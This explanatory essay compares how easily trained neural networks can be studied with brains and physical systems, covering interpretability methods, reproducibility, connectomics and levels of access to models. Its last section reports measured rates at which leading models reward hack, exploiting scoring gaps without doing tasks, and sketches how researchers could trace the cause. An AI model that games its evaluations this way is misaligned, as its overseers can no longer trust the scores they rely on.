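# How Easy Trained Neural Networks Are to Study, and What Limits Progress in Understanding Them

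## What is claimed when trained networks are called easy to study?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar parts. Current language models, image generators and game-playing programs all use such networks. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, and an automatic procedure called training sets these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can read all of them, but usually cannot explain how they produce a given answer. Some researchers conclude from this access that networks should be easier to understand than nature, and they blame slow progress on the habits of the research community. Others blame the complexity of the networks. Weighing these views requires knowing something about how a network works and distinguishing the several meanings of "easy to study".

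### How a network computes and learns

The small parts are called units, or neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The first layer might take in the brightness of pixels or numbers that stand for words, and the last might produce a label or a probability for every word that could come next. Activations change with the input, but the weights, also called parameters, stay the same unless someone trains or edits the network.

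Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that a large language model may have billions or trillions of parameters. Researchers cannot work out in advance which values will work, so they start with random ones. The model then predicts the next word in one snippet of text after another, and after each prediction a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely.

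The nudge has an exact form. Write θ for the list of all weights and L(θ) for the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its data with those weights. The basic learning rule, gradient descent, is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) is the list of weights after t steps. The gradient ∇L gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The minus sign moves each weight the other way, and the learning rate η sets the size of the move. Take a "network" with one weight that computes θx, and a single training example in which the input 2 should give 6. With squared error as the loss, L(θ) = (2θ − 6)². Starting from θ = 1 the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.6. The next step takes it to 2.92, and further steps close in on the right answer, 3. Real training uses refinements of this rule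 and estimates the gradient from small batches of data, but the principle is the same. A "trained" network is one for which this process has stopped, leaving a fixed set of weights.

### Five properties behind one phrase

A researcher who calls a trained network easy to study may mean its observability, the extent to which researchers can read its internal quantities. This observability is nearly complete. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a researcher with the code and enough storage can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value in a training run.

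Separately, researchers can intervene on a network by changing an internal quantity to see what depends on it. Ablation removes a unit or fixes its activation at a set value. In activation patching, researchers record the activations of certain components while a model processes one prompt, then insert those values while it processes another. They have used this to pinpoint where a language model stores certain facts. Intervening is easy, but the results can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports cases where strong evidence indicated that a concept was in one part of a model, yet editing a different part changed the model's knowledge of it.

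A trained network does not always give the same output when it is run again on the same input. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

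The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting difference in the last digits occasionally changes which of two nearly tied words the model picks. Once the team fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, fixing the order increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

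Training is harder to repeat than running a finished model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting a bit-for-bit identical result on different hardware. Ordinary training frameworks offer at most determinism, so someone who follows a published recipe exactly still ends up with slightly different weights. Small differences can matter a good deal. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model. Donaghy and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can replay any single step on ordinary hardware and check it exactly. This took about five times the computing time of an optimised run. At much larger scale, *Taming Bitwise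 Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4's training software as deterministic from end to end. Exact repetition, which biologists cannot achieve with any animal, is therefore possible for those who can supply the necessary computation.

The rules that govern a network are also known from the start, because people wrote them. The essay *thoughts on learning mechanics*, which discusses Simon and colleagues' paper, calls deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) the opposite of physics in this respect. Physicists found Newton's second law first and learned only later that it was a limiting case of relativity, whereas researchers who study networks know the lowest-level law before any of the approximate ones. The essay sets aside the computer's own arithmetic on the grounds that it makes no meaningful difference to the dynamics. Given the one-bit result,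 that can be true of averages such as the loss but hardly of the particular weights a run produces.

The last property, and the one most people mean by understanding, is that a short description can predict what the system will do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines this kind of structure as compressibility. A system has structure if the process that generates it can be stated in fewer bits than it takes to list the observations. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with two board games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to say how good a position is. Any small set of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve play, even after centuries of instructional books. Lillicrap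 and Kording expect networks that do complicated things to resemble Go. In the evidence they had in 2019, networks that classify photographs did not readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and a person could not follow even the shrunken versions.

### Liu's argument that AI is simpler to study than physics

Ziming Liu's blog post *What's the difference* (January 2026) states the optimistic view in full. Liu, who was planning a course on the "physics of AI" at Tsinghua University, writes that physics was slowed because physicists started from the scales that human senses can reach and took centuries to build the microscopes and telescopes they needed to go smaller and larger. His premise is that AI has no such bottleneck. In his view, computing power limits how large a network one can train, but nothing else limits observation, and one can in principle follow every weight and neuron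 throughout training.

Liu also argues that a network's smallest parts (neurons, weights, the gradient descent step) and its outer boundary (the whole network) are both known, whereas physicists do not know whether electrons or quarks have parts, or what lies beyond the universe. His last point is that the system is closed. Since people train the network themselves, they know exactly how it evolves, and no "new physics" can enter from outside. It must therefore always be possible in principle to explain large-scale behavior by small-scale behavior, although Liu adds that the explanation will not always be useful. He concludes that studying AI is "technically a simpler game than physics" and that the main obstacle is publication culture, a complaint he had already made in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025).

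This argument is hard to fault on observability and known rules, but its conclusion also requires a short description, which the premises don't establish. Go satisfies all the premises. Everything on the board is visible, the smallest part is a stone and the largest is the board, the rules are complete, and nothing enters from outside. Yet good play still has no known summary. Liu comes close to this objection when he compares AI with mathematics, which he considers harder even though its smallest parts, the axioms, are also known. He says this is because chains of symbols can go on without limit while a network has a fixed size, but a Go board also has a fixed size.

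The premise of closure also needs a qualification, which Liu provides in a companion post, *Physics of AI – How to Begin* (2026). Researchers know and control the process that generates synthetic data, such as sums produced by a program, but nobody fully knows the process behind real data. A training run on web text is closed in the sense that a fixed collection of text goes in and a set of weights comes out. Still, much of what one would like to explain about the weights comes from the text, and so from the world that produced it.

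Liu admits two difficulties. The first is how to define levels between the single neuron and the whole network, and what to measure at each. He writes that neurons, weights and representations are clear enough, but circuits (groups of parts said to carry out a particular computation) and modules are not. Researchers also need a phenomenon in order to know which quantity to measure, but they need the measurement to see the phenomenon. Liu's solution is to start somewhere and iterate. For example, to make the vague idea that a network "learns features" more concrete, he counts how many of its neurons behave nonlinearly.

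The other difficulty is connecting the levels, once they exist, with explanations that are both simple and true. He says he has "no clue" how to do this and trusts that more experiments will help.

Liu can point to small-scale successes. Some networks show grokking, which means they fit their training examples early but begin to handle new examples only much later. Liu and his co-authors found that this delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training, so halving the setting doubles the delay. This short description has predictive power, but it covers only one phenomenon. Liu's two difficulties leave open whether there are enough such descriptions and whether they fit together. In *When should I use physics of AI?*, Liu completely agreed with a student who suggested that the approach would suit some problems and not others.

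### "Not opacity, but complexity"

Simon and colleagues start from nearly the same facts. They list four ingredients of a deep learning system (the architecture, the data, the task that the loss expresses, and the learning rule) and observe that nothing about the learning process is hidden. To explain why there is no theory yet, they say that the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". The four ingredients interact to produce nonlinear, coupled, high-dimensional dynamics that depend in subtle ways on settings such as the learning rate. Each item of data can be inspected, but no one has yet found a simple way to characterise the data as a whole.

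Adding one weight to the earlier example shows what coupling means. The network now computes θ₁θ₂x, with two layers of one unit each and no nonlinear function between them. The gradient for θ₁ is 2xθ₂(θ₁θ₂x − y), where y is the correct answer, so how far θ₁ moves depends on the current value of θ₂, and vice versa. The network can still compute only a straight line, but its path through training is nonlinear. Mathematicians can solve this case, but nobody can write down the solution for a network with a billion weights and nonlinear units trained on the text of the web, even though the rule for each step fits on one line.

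Liu agrees with Simon and colleagues about access to trained networks but disagrees that the subject is intrinsically hard. Simon and colleagues nevertheless expect regularities beneath the complexity and give several lines of evidence for them. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, also hopes for such regularities and looks to the physics of complex systems for the tools, but concedes that "we hardly understand how it works".

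### Training, mechanism and behaviour

Part of the disagreement arises because understanding a network can mean understanding the training process, which turns random weights into useful ones, or the mechanism inside a single finished network. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. After training, however, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody the two researchers knew felt they grasped how it worked. They recommend describing networks by architecture, objective and learning rule, and for the same reason they advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses that kind of description and notes that it leaves out the dataset. The trained network depends on the dataset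 too, and nobody has a compact version of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which many of these networks were trained.

Understanding the recipe is also less than understanding the process. Someone can know every line of the training code and be unable to say what loss the run will reach, or when an ability will appear. Simon and colleagues want to predict such things mathematically and call the project learning mechanics. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the internal features and circuits by which a trained network produces its behaviour, takes on the finished network. (A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents internally.)

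Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Above both they place a psychology, which studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They liken the three to the levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to analyse any computing system: its physical implementation, the algorithm it follows, and what it computes. Learning mechanics is quantitative but too low-level to settle questions of meaning, which mechanistic interpretability can address, though so far mostly by relying on human judgement. They hope that training will eventually explain the structures that interpretability researchers find, as evolution explains those that biologists find.

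The analogy with physics is imperfect. A physicist can describe a gas by temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Lillicrap and Kording object that brain cells are different, since each may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Their objection seems to apply equally to the units of a trained network. It is a weaker objection to learning mechanics, which aims to describe coarse averages such as the loss, than to the hope of a brief account of everything one network has learned.

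### What might be holding understanding back

Trained networks are easy to observe and intervene on by the standards of other sciences, yet understanding of them has lagged. The works above suggest four explanations, each with a testable implication.

Researchers may have less access to trained networks in practice than in principle. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model: closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's interface; open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone may download; and fully open models, which come with their training data and recipe. Liu concedes that universities cannot afford to train the largest models. If access matters most, we should expect researchers to understand open models far better than closed ones of similar size.

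If complexity is the main obstacle, small networks should give way while large ones resist, even where researchers can see everything in both.

The tests used to check explanations may be too weak to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Liu complains that interpretability has no agreed level at which an explanation counts as complete, and Simon and colleagues note that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. If the tests are too weak, many published explanations should fail harder ones.

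Finally, Liu's own answer is that research culture limits progress. If this is right, there should be many cheap, informative experiments on networks that researchers could run today but don't, or that they run but never publish.

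## What can be measured in a network that cannot be measured in a brain or in nature?

Researchers who call trained networks easy to study are usually comparing them with the brain. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies what goes on inside networks, makes this comparison in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He writes that he knows little neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's, and he gives six reasons and a bonus. Far larger brain maps and recordings have been published since then, so his reasons need checking against what neuroscientists can do now.

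A network small enough to work out by hand shows what the advantages amount to. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, a function known as exclusive-or.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
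| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

### Recording every unit

Running the network four times fills in this table, which then records every unit's response to every possible input, without noise. Olah's first advantage is that researchers can do much the same with large networks. They often record how every neuron in an image network responds to millions of pictures, and they can return to the same, unchanged neurons if they need another recording. To reproduce a recording exactly, the software must add its numbers in a fixed order, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed, and studying the largest models also requires the weights and a good deal of money. Researchers can't record a large network's response to every possible input, as they can for the small network with its four inputs, because even a modest image classifier could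 receive far too many different pictures.

Calcium imaging is the closest biologists have come to recording every neuron in a brain at once. Researchers breed animals whose neurons glow when calcium enters them, as it does when they are active, and film the glow. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the individual neurons at once. Researchers have reached about 80% in zebrafish larvae and roughly half in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. In mice they have recorded around a million neurons, about 1% of the brain. Most of these films run at 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to pick out single spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which many neurons signal. Electrodes are fast enough but typically sample only hundreds to a few thousand cells.

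*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt so far to record activity and map wiring in the same piece of mammalian brain. The project, MICrONS, covered an estimated 75,909 neurons in one mouse, which watched videos with its head clamped still. The team recorded the neurons in 14 separate scans of about 84 minutes each, yielding 115,372 cell recordings in total, or roughly 8,000 per scan. All the recorded cells were excitatory neurons, which tend to raise the activity of the cells they connect to. In every scan, the team also replayed the same minute of film ten times to check that the cells responded reliably. Their responses were unreliable when the mouse was not engaged with the film.

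### Weights as well as wiring

Olah's second advantage is that a network comes with its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, and also with the strength of every connection. A researcher who knew the small network's wiring, and knew that h₂ lowers the output but not by how much, could not tell which function the network computes. It computes exclusive-or if h₂'s weight is −2, but ordinary "or" if the weight is −1, because the output on (1,1) is then 2 − 1 = 1.

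Biologists obtain connectomes by cutting a preserved brain into very thin slices, photographing the slices with an electron microscope, and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. The first, of *C. elegans*, took 15 years and combined slices from several worms. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. For the MICrONS mouse, Bae and colleagues cut about a cubic millimetre of cortex into 27,972 slices and photographed them for some six months. Software found 524 million synapses but also made tracing errors that people have to correct. By September 2024 they had corrected the axons, or output fibres, of 1,433 neurons.

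These maps do not include measured weights. Electron microscope images show little about the molecules at a synapse, so the fly map relies on predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. The chemical is only a clue to whether a connection excites or inhibits.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well a connectome predicts neural responses without this information. They stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time, recorded how the others responded, and compared the results with a simulation built from the connectome. The simulation took connection strengths from the anatomy and estimated the signs from gene activity. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, the agreement (R²) was below zero, which means that predicting the average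 response every time would have been more accurate.

The team then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but stayed poor. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they have no synapse with. In mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still badly. A worm's connectome therefore omits the strengths and signs of its connections, as well as some of the channels through which neurons affect each other. In an artificial network, one unit can affect another only through the operations written in the code, so all the channels are known.

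Wiring alone can still be informative. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built from the fly connectome have correctly predicted neural responses and circuit functions involved in feeding and grooming. But He, Achterberg and colleagues point out in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) that the worm's full wiring diagram alone was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour. Missing weights and channels may partly explain this. Jonas and Kording (2017) addressed the separate question of whether a complete record would be enough by applying neuroscientists' methods to a microprocessor.

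### Exact copies and cell types

Olah thinks people underrate the third advantage he lists, weight-tying, in which designers force many neurons to share the same weights. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images when he wrote, a neuron that responds to an edge in one small patch of the picture has an exact copy for every other patch, so anyone who understands one copy understands them all. Olah estimates that this often cuts the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for a small team to study individually.

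Brains have a looser version of this. According to Dorkenwald and colleagues, biologists have sorted the fly's neurons into more than 8,400 types, or fewer than 17 per type on average. Neurons of the same type are similar but not identical, so a finding about one is only a good guess about another.

This advantage has shrunk since 2021. Language models also tie weights, by reusing the same ones at every position in a text, but a large model still has millions of distinct units.

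### Designing the stimulus

A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be responding to the whole head, an ear, fur, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. Olah calls this one of the thorniest problems in his work, because researchers don't have a list of the things a neuron might be doing. His fourth advantage is a technique called feature visualization. It starts from an image of random noise and computes how the neuron's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then adjusts the pixels to increase the activation, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron more active, though researchers usually add constraints to keep the image legible, and these also shape the result.

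The method cannot distinguish h₁ from h₂ in the exclusive-or network if the inputs must stay between 0 and 1. Both units are most active at (1,1), so their visualizations are identical, even though h₁ counts the inputs that are on and h₂ responds only when both are. Telling them apart requires a weaker stimulus such as (1,0), for which h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.

A neuroscientist cannot compute the gradient of a living cell, but can train an artificial network to imitate the cell and study the network instead. The MICrONS researchers did this. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model trained on the responses of mouse neurons to natural videos. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used such a network to work out what individual neurons respond to, which gets round the shortage of time for recording from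 the animal. But an image optimised on the network may contain things that excite the network and make no difference to the real neuron, a worry Olah had already raised about earlier work of this kind. Checking for this requires a further experiment on the animal.

### Ablation and patching

Olah's fifth advantage is intervention. On the input (1,1), the small network has h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 0. Ablating h₂, by fixing it at 0, raises y from 0 to 2. This shows that h₂ is necessary for the correct output on (1,1), and that without it the network only counts how many inputs are 1. The same ablation changes nothing on the other three inputs, because h₂ is already 0. A researcher who tested only those inputs would wrongly conclude that h₂ never affects the output. The size of the effect also depends on the replacement value. On (1,1), fixing h₂ at 0.25, its average over the four inputs, gives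 y = 1.5 instead of 2.

Activation patching is a finer test, which copies an activation from one run into another. On (1,0), h₁ is 1. Copying that value into the run on (1,1), while leaving h₂ unchanged, gives y = 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. Both h₁ and y fall by 1, so y depends on h₁, and the size of the change matches h₁'s weight of 1. But the network's output on (1,0) is 1, not −1, so h₁ does not carry the whole difference between the two inputs. Patching h₂ as well brings y to 1.

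The intact network never produces the value −1. It appeared because the patch created a combination of h₁ and h₂ that none of the four inputs can produce, since h₂ is normally 1 only when h₁ is 2. The network's behaviour in such a state may be a poor guide to what it normally does. This problem is harder to notice in large networks, because nobody has a full table of the states that can occur.

Olah gives examples from real networks. Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from an image generator's pictures by ablating neurons. Hilton and colleagues ablated features in a game-playing program so that it no longer reacted to one kind of enemy but otherwise kept its skills. Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and spliced the rebuilt part into the original.

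The closest biological method is optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light can switch them on or off. For the worm atlas, Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per animal, or at most 80 times per worm. With 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and covered 186 of the head's 188 neurons at least once. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those measured, passed their strict test for a reliable connection. *TWISP*, which describes the strain of worm they used, reports that stimulating a neuron called AIYL produced large responses in two others, AIML and AIMR, although no known synapse directly links AIY neurons to AIM neurons.

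These experiments are much cruder than setting h₂ to zero. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes had left them less active than ordinary worms. The targeted neuron did not respond equally to the light each time. Other neurons responded inconsistently, and for many pairs the response varied in size, timing and even sign between trials and between worms. The experimenters could stimulate a neuron but could not set its activity to an exact value while holding everything else fixed, as patching requires. Targeting is even less precise in larger animals. Zanichelli and colleagues write that most optogenetic work in zebrafish larvae still targets whole regions, because reliable control of single neurons remains difficult.

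### Many researchers, one specimen

The last of Olah's six advantages is that everyone can study exactly the same network. He and his collaborators all know that neuron 4c:447 in the standard copy of InceptionV1 is a car detector, and they can build on one another's findings about individual neurons. Neuroscientists studying the same species work with different animals, and they can lose track of a neuron when a probe comes out, the animal dies, or the neuron itself changes.

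This problem is more serious the more individuals differ, and the new connectomes offer some evidence of how much they do. Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two *C. elegans* worms of the same sex and age, even though the species is known for its uniform nervous system. The fly looks more regular. The 2024 map largely matched an earlier map of part of another fly's brain in the number of cells of each type and in the strong connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that one brain can serve as a reference for other flies, with exceptions such as the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, where the main neurons vary a good deal.

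The data from the MICrONS mouse are public, so researchers anywhere can examine the same neurons and request corrections to the parts they care about. But making the map required killing the mouse, so researchers who form a new hypothesis about a particular cell from its wiring can't go back and stimulate that cell.

Networks have a related limitation, because researchers who share a network are all studying the same set of weights. Retraining InceptionV1 from different random numbers gives different weights, and neuron 447 may then have nothing to do with cars. Researchers therefore have to show each time whether findings from Olah's web of known neurons carry over to other networks.

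Olah also points to an ethical advantage of studying networks, since ablating a unit hurts no animal and needs no approval from an ethics board. He adds that people should think critically about whether networks might at some point deserve moral consideration. By 2026 he was listing that possibility among his worries.

### What instruments can reach in physics

Physicists face the same obstacles, usually in a harsher form. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and no instrument can follow each of them. An ordinary light microscope blurs details smaller than about 200 nanometres. Researchers need other instruments to see finer details, and each covers its own range of sizes. Quantum mechanics rules out measuring a particle's position and momentum together with unlimited precision. Astronomers cannot remove a star to see what changes. In a network, by contrast, researchers can use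 the same few lines of code to read or change a single weight, a layer or the whole model. Liu builds his case on this contrast.

Physics has some advantages of its own. All electrons are identical, much like tied weights in a network, so laboratories in Tokyo and Geneva can study the same kind of electron. The history of physics also casts some doubt on how much access matters. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations and despairs of the stars' "giant inscrutable movements". The post argues that inscrutability is in the observer rather than in the thing observed, because Kepler soon drew his laws from those same tables.

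Brahe measured where planets appeared in the sky, without a telescope and without any way to intervene on them. His data were far poorer than the log of any training run, yet Kepler found three short laws in them. One explanation is that planetary motion has short laws to find. Full access to a system does not guarantee that such laws exist, as Go shows.

### Do brains have an advantage of their own?

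In 2026 Olah made the comparison to neuroscientists in a video keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. The organisers did not post the recording, at his request, but an attendee described the talk in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to that account, Olah argued that brains and language models both have neurons, but language models are easier to study. If researchers cannot work out language models, he argued, they probably cannot work out the brain either.

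The attendee, also a neuroscientist, agreed that a researcher can freeze a model, reset it, and run orders of magnitude more tests than anyone could run on a mouse. But the attendee objected that Olah had misjudged his audience, which applauded a hostile question. The attendee argued that many scientists who mainly wanted to study intelligent systems have already left for AI, and those who remain want to understand animals. This objection concerns what is worth studying and doesn't dispute that networks are easier to study.

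A different objection is that brains contain anatomical modules that stay in place. The substantia nigra, a small midbrain structure important for movement, has the same location and much the same function in every healthy person, and many other animals have a counterpart. Genes largely determine the brain's long-range wiring before birth, and later learning mostly makes local adjustments. A network's training starts from random numbers, so a given function may end up in one group of units or spread across many layers, and may end up somewhere else if the network is retrained. A brain could therefore be harder to read than a network but easier to navigate, in which case failure with language models would not imply failure with brains.

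Early neuroscientists made discoveries about brains despite having very limited access to them. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward, and in 1963 Robert Heath reported similar results in humans. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a LessWrong post, compares their position to studying alien machines that cannot be copied, paused or run again, with at most ten electrodes per machine and the technology of the 1960s. Few people would expect much progress under those conditions. The post concludes that brains must be much more interpretable than current networks, perhaps because their connections are sparse and their regions specialised. It also allows for other explanations, such as selective publication and the far greater effort that has gone into studying brains.

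The reward experiments gave researchers a way to change behaviour without showing them how the mechanism works. AI researchers have since found similar ways to change what models do. In 2024 Anthropic identified a pattern of activations in its model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the company amplified it, Claude steered every conversation towards the bridge. Brains are still easier to work with in one respect, because the places to intervene are roughly the same from one individual to the next, while researchers have to search each new model afresh. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability assume that the same features and circuits recur in different networks, even if in different locations, which would partly make up for this difficulty. The assumption is one that He and colleagues list among the field's main premises.

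*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that, among systems made of very large numbers of simple, connected units, those that use synchronous matrix operations are "by far the easiest to understand". Animals and engineers have so far reached general abilities only with systems of this kind. In a neural network, a matrix is a table of the weights between two layers. The computer multiplies it by the activations of one layer to get those of the next, updating all the units in a layer together. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, which makes cause and effect harder to trace. In networks built as physical circuits, with weights stored in the material itself, reading even one connection strength might be very difficult.

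This answers only part of the objection, because it concerns how easy the parts are to read, while the objection concerns how they are organised. Matrices could be both readable and modular if engineers joined them through fixed, narrow channels, but it is unsettled how far engineers could take this without making the model less capable. The post attributes most of the difficulty to the subject matter. A model that predicts all human writing has to represent much of what people write about, so the post's author expects any system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 to be hard to interpret at first, whatever its parts. Nobody can yet check this prediction, which concerns systems that have not been built.

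## Who can look inside the largest models, and at what cost?

The comparison with brains and physics assumes that the researcher has a copy of the network. Most people who work with the strongest language models don't have one. They can only send prompts and read replies, and the company that built the model keeps everything else. Donaghy and colleagues' three categories of model (closed, open-weight and fully open) describe outsiders' access. A developer's own staff have a fourth, wider level of access.

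### Four degrees of access

The differences are easiest to see by taking one question, such as why models reward hack, which means exploiting a gap in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. In late 2026 the start-up Gray Swan measured how often leading models do this. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, a Ukrainian report on TechCrunch's coverage, gives rates of 0.8% over 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three are closed models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is also closed, and it overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in a widely used ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

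Outsiders can use prompts and replies to count how often a model cheats, but not to find out what differs inside Astra and Gemini. They don't even know how large such models are. The comparison table in *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, a download page from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, gives parameter counts for five open-weight models but has only dashes for two versions of GPT-5.6 and for Claude Sonnet 5. Companies can also restrict access to the replies. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to approved customers.

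A researcher who can download the weights can do every experiment described so far on a finished network. To study reward hacking, they could record activations on tasks where the model cheats and on tasks where it doesn't, then patch activations from one run into the other to find which ones cause the cheating. Plenty of suitable models are available, since Gray Swan found some of the highest rates of reward hacking in open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. Assodigitale's *Laguna S2.1, Inkling e Kimi K3 rilanciano i modelli open* lists very large open-weight models, including Thinking Machines' Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion. At two bytes per weight, LongCat-2.0 takes up 3.2 terabytes.

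Researchers can't tell from the weights alone how the model came to cheat. They also need the training data and the checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. They could then look for when cheating first appears, search the data for examples of it, and resume training from an earlier checkpoint with those examples removed. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its Olmo models with this material. According to *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026), researchers use these models to trace behaviour back to the training data and to study how models acquire and forget knowledge. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in March 2026 Ai2 added Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

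Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open models and found that none came with the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the largest exception, a family of six models from the K2 Team at IFM. The biggest has about 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The team has released 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code.

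Even this release has gaps. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported at the launch in September that the release included the data and intermediate checkpoints, but IFM initially offered only the final checkpoint on the largest model's download page and promised the rest. For the later stages of training, the team published the software that generates the data instead of the data. The largest model also has only 68 checkpoints for more than 17 trillion tokens of training, so neighbouring ones are on average about 250 billion tokens apart. If an ability appeared suddenly between two checkpoints, a researcher would know only roughly when.

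A developer's staff can change the training and run it again, study models before release, and see the runs that the company abandoned. Ai2 estimated in one internal analysis that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. Closed companies rarely publish their exploratory runs, which may hold much of the evidence about how training choices affect a network.

### What it takes to record a large model

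In principle, anyone with the weights can record every activation. In practice, the size of the record soon becomes a problem. Consider a language model with 60 layers that passes a list of 8,192 numbers from each layer to the next. Storing each number in two bytes takes

60 × 8,192 × 2 = 983,040 bytes,

or about one megabyte for every token the model reads. A billion tokens therefore take up about one petabyte, or a million gigabytes, although the text itself would fit on a cheap memory stick. The same calculation for four of the K2-Horizon models gives:

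| Model | Layers | Numbers per layer | Storage per token | Storage per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 28 | 1,536 | 86 kilobytes | 86 terabytes |
| 7B | 36 | 4,096 | 295 kilobytes | 295 terabytes |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 655 kilobytes | 655 terabytes |
| 375B | 61 | 6,144 | 750 kilobytes | 750 terabytes |

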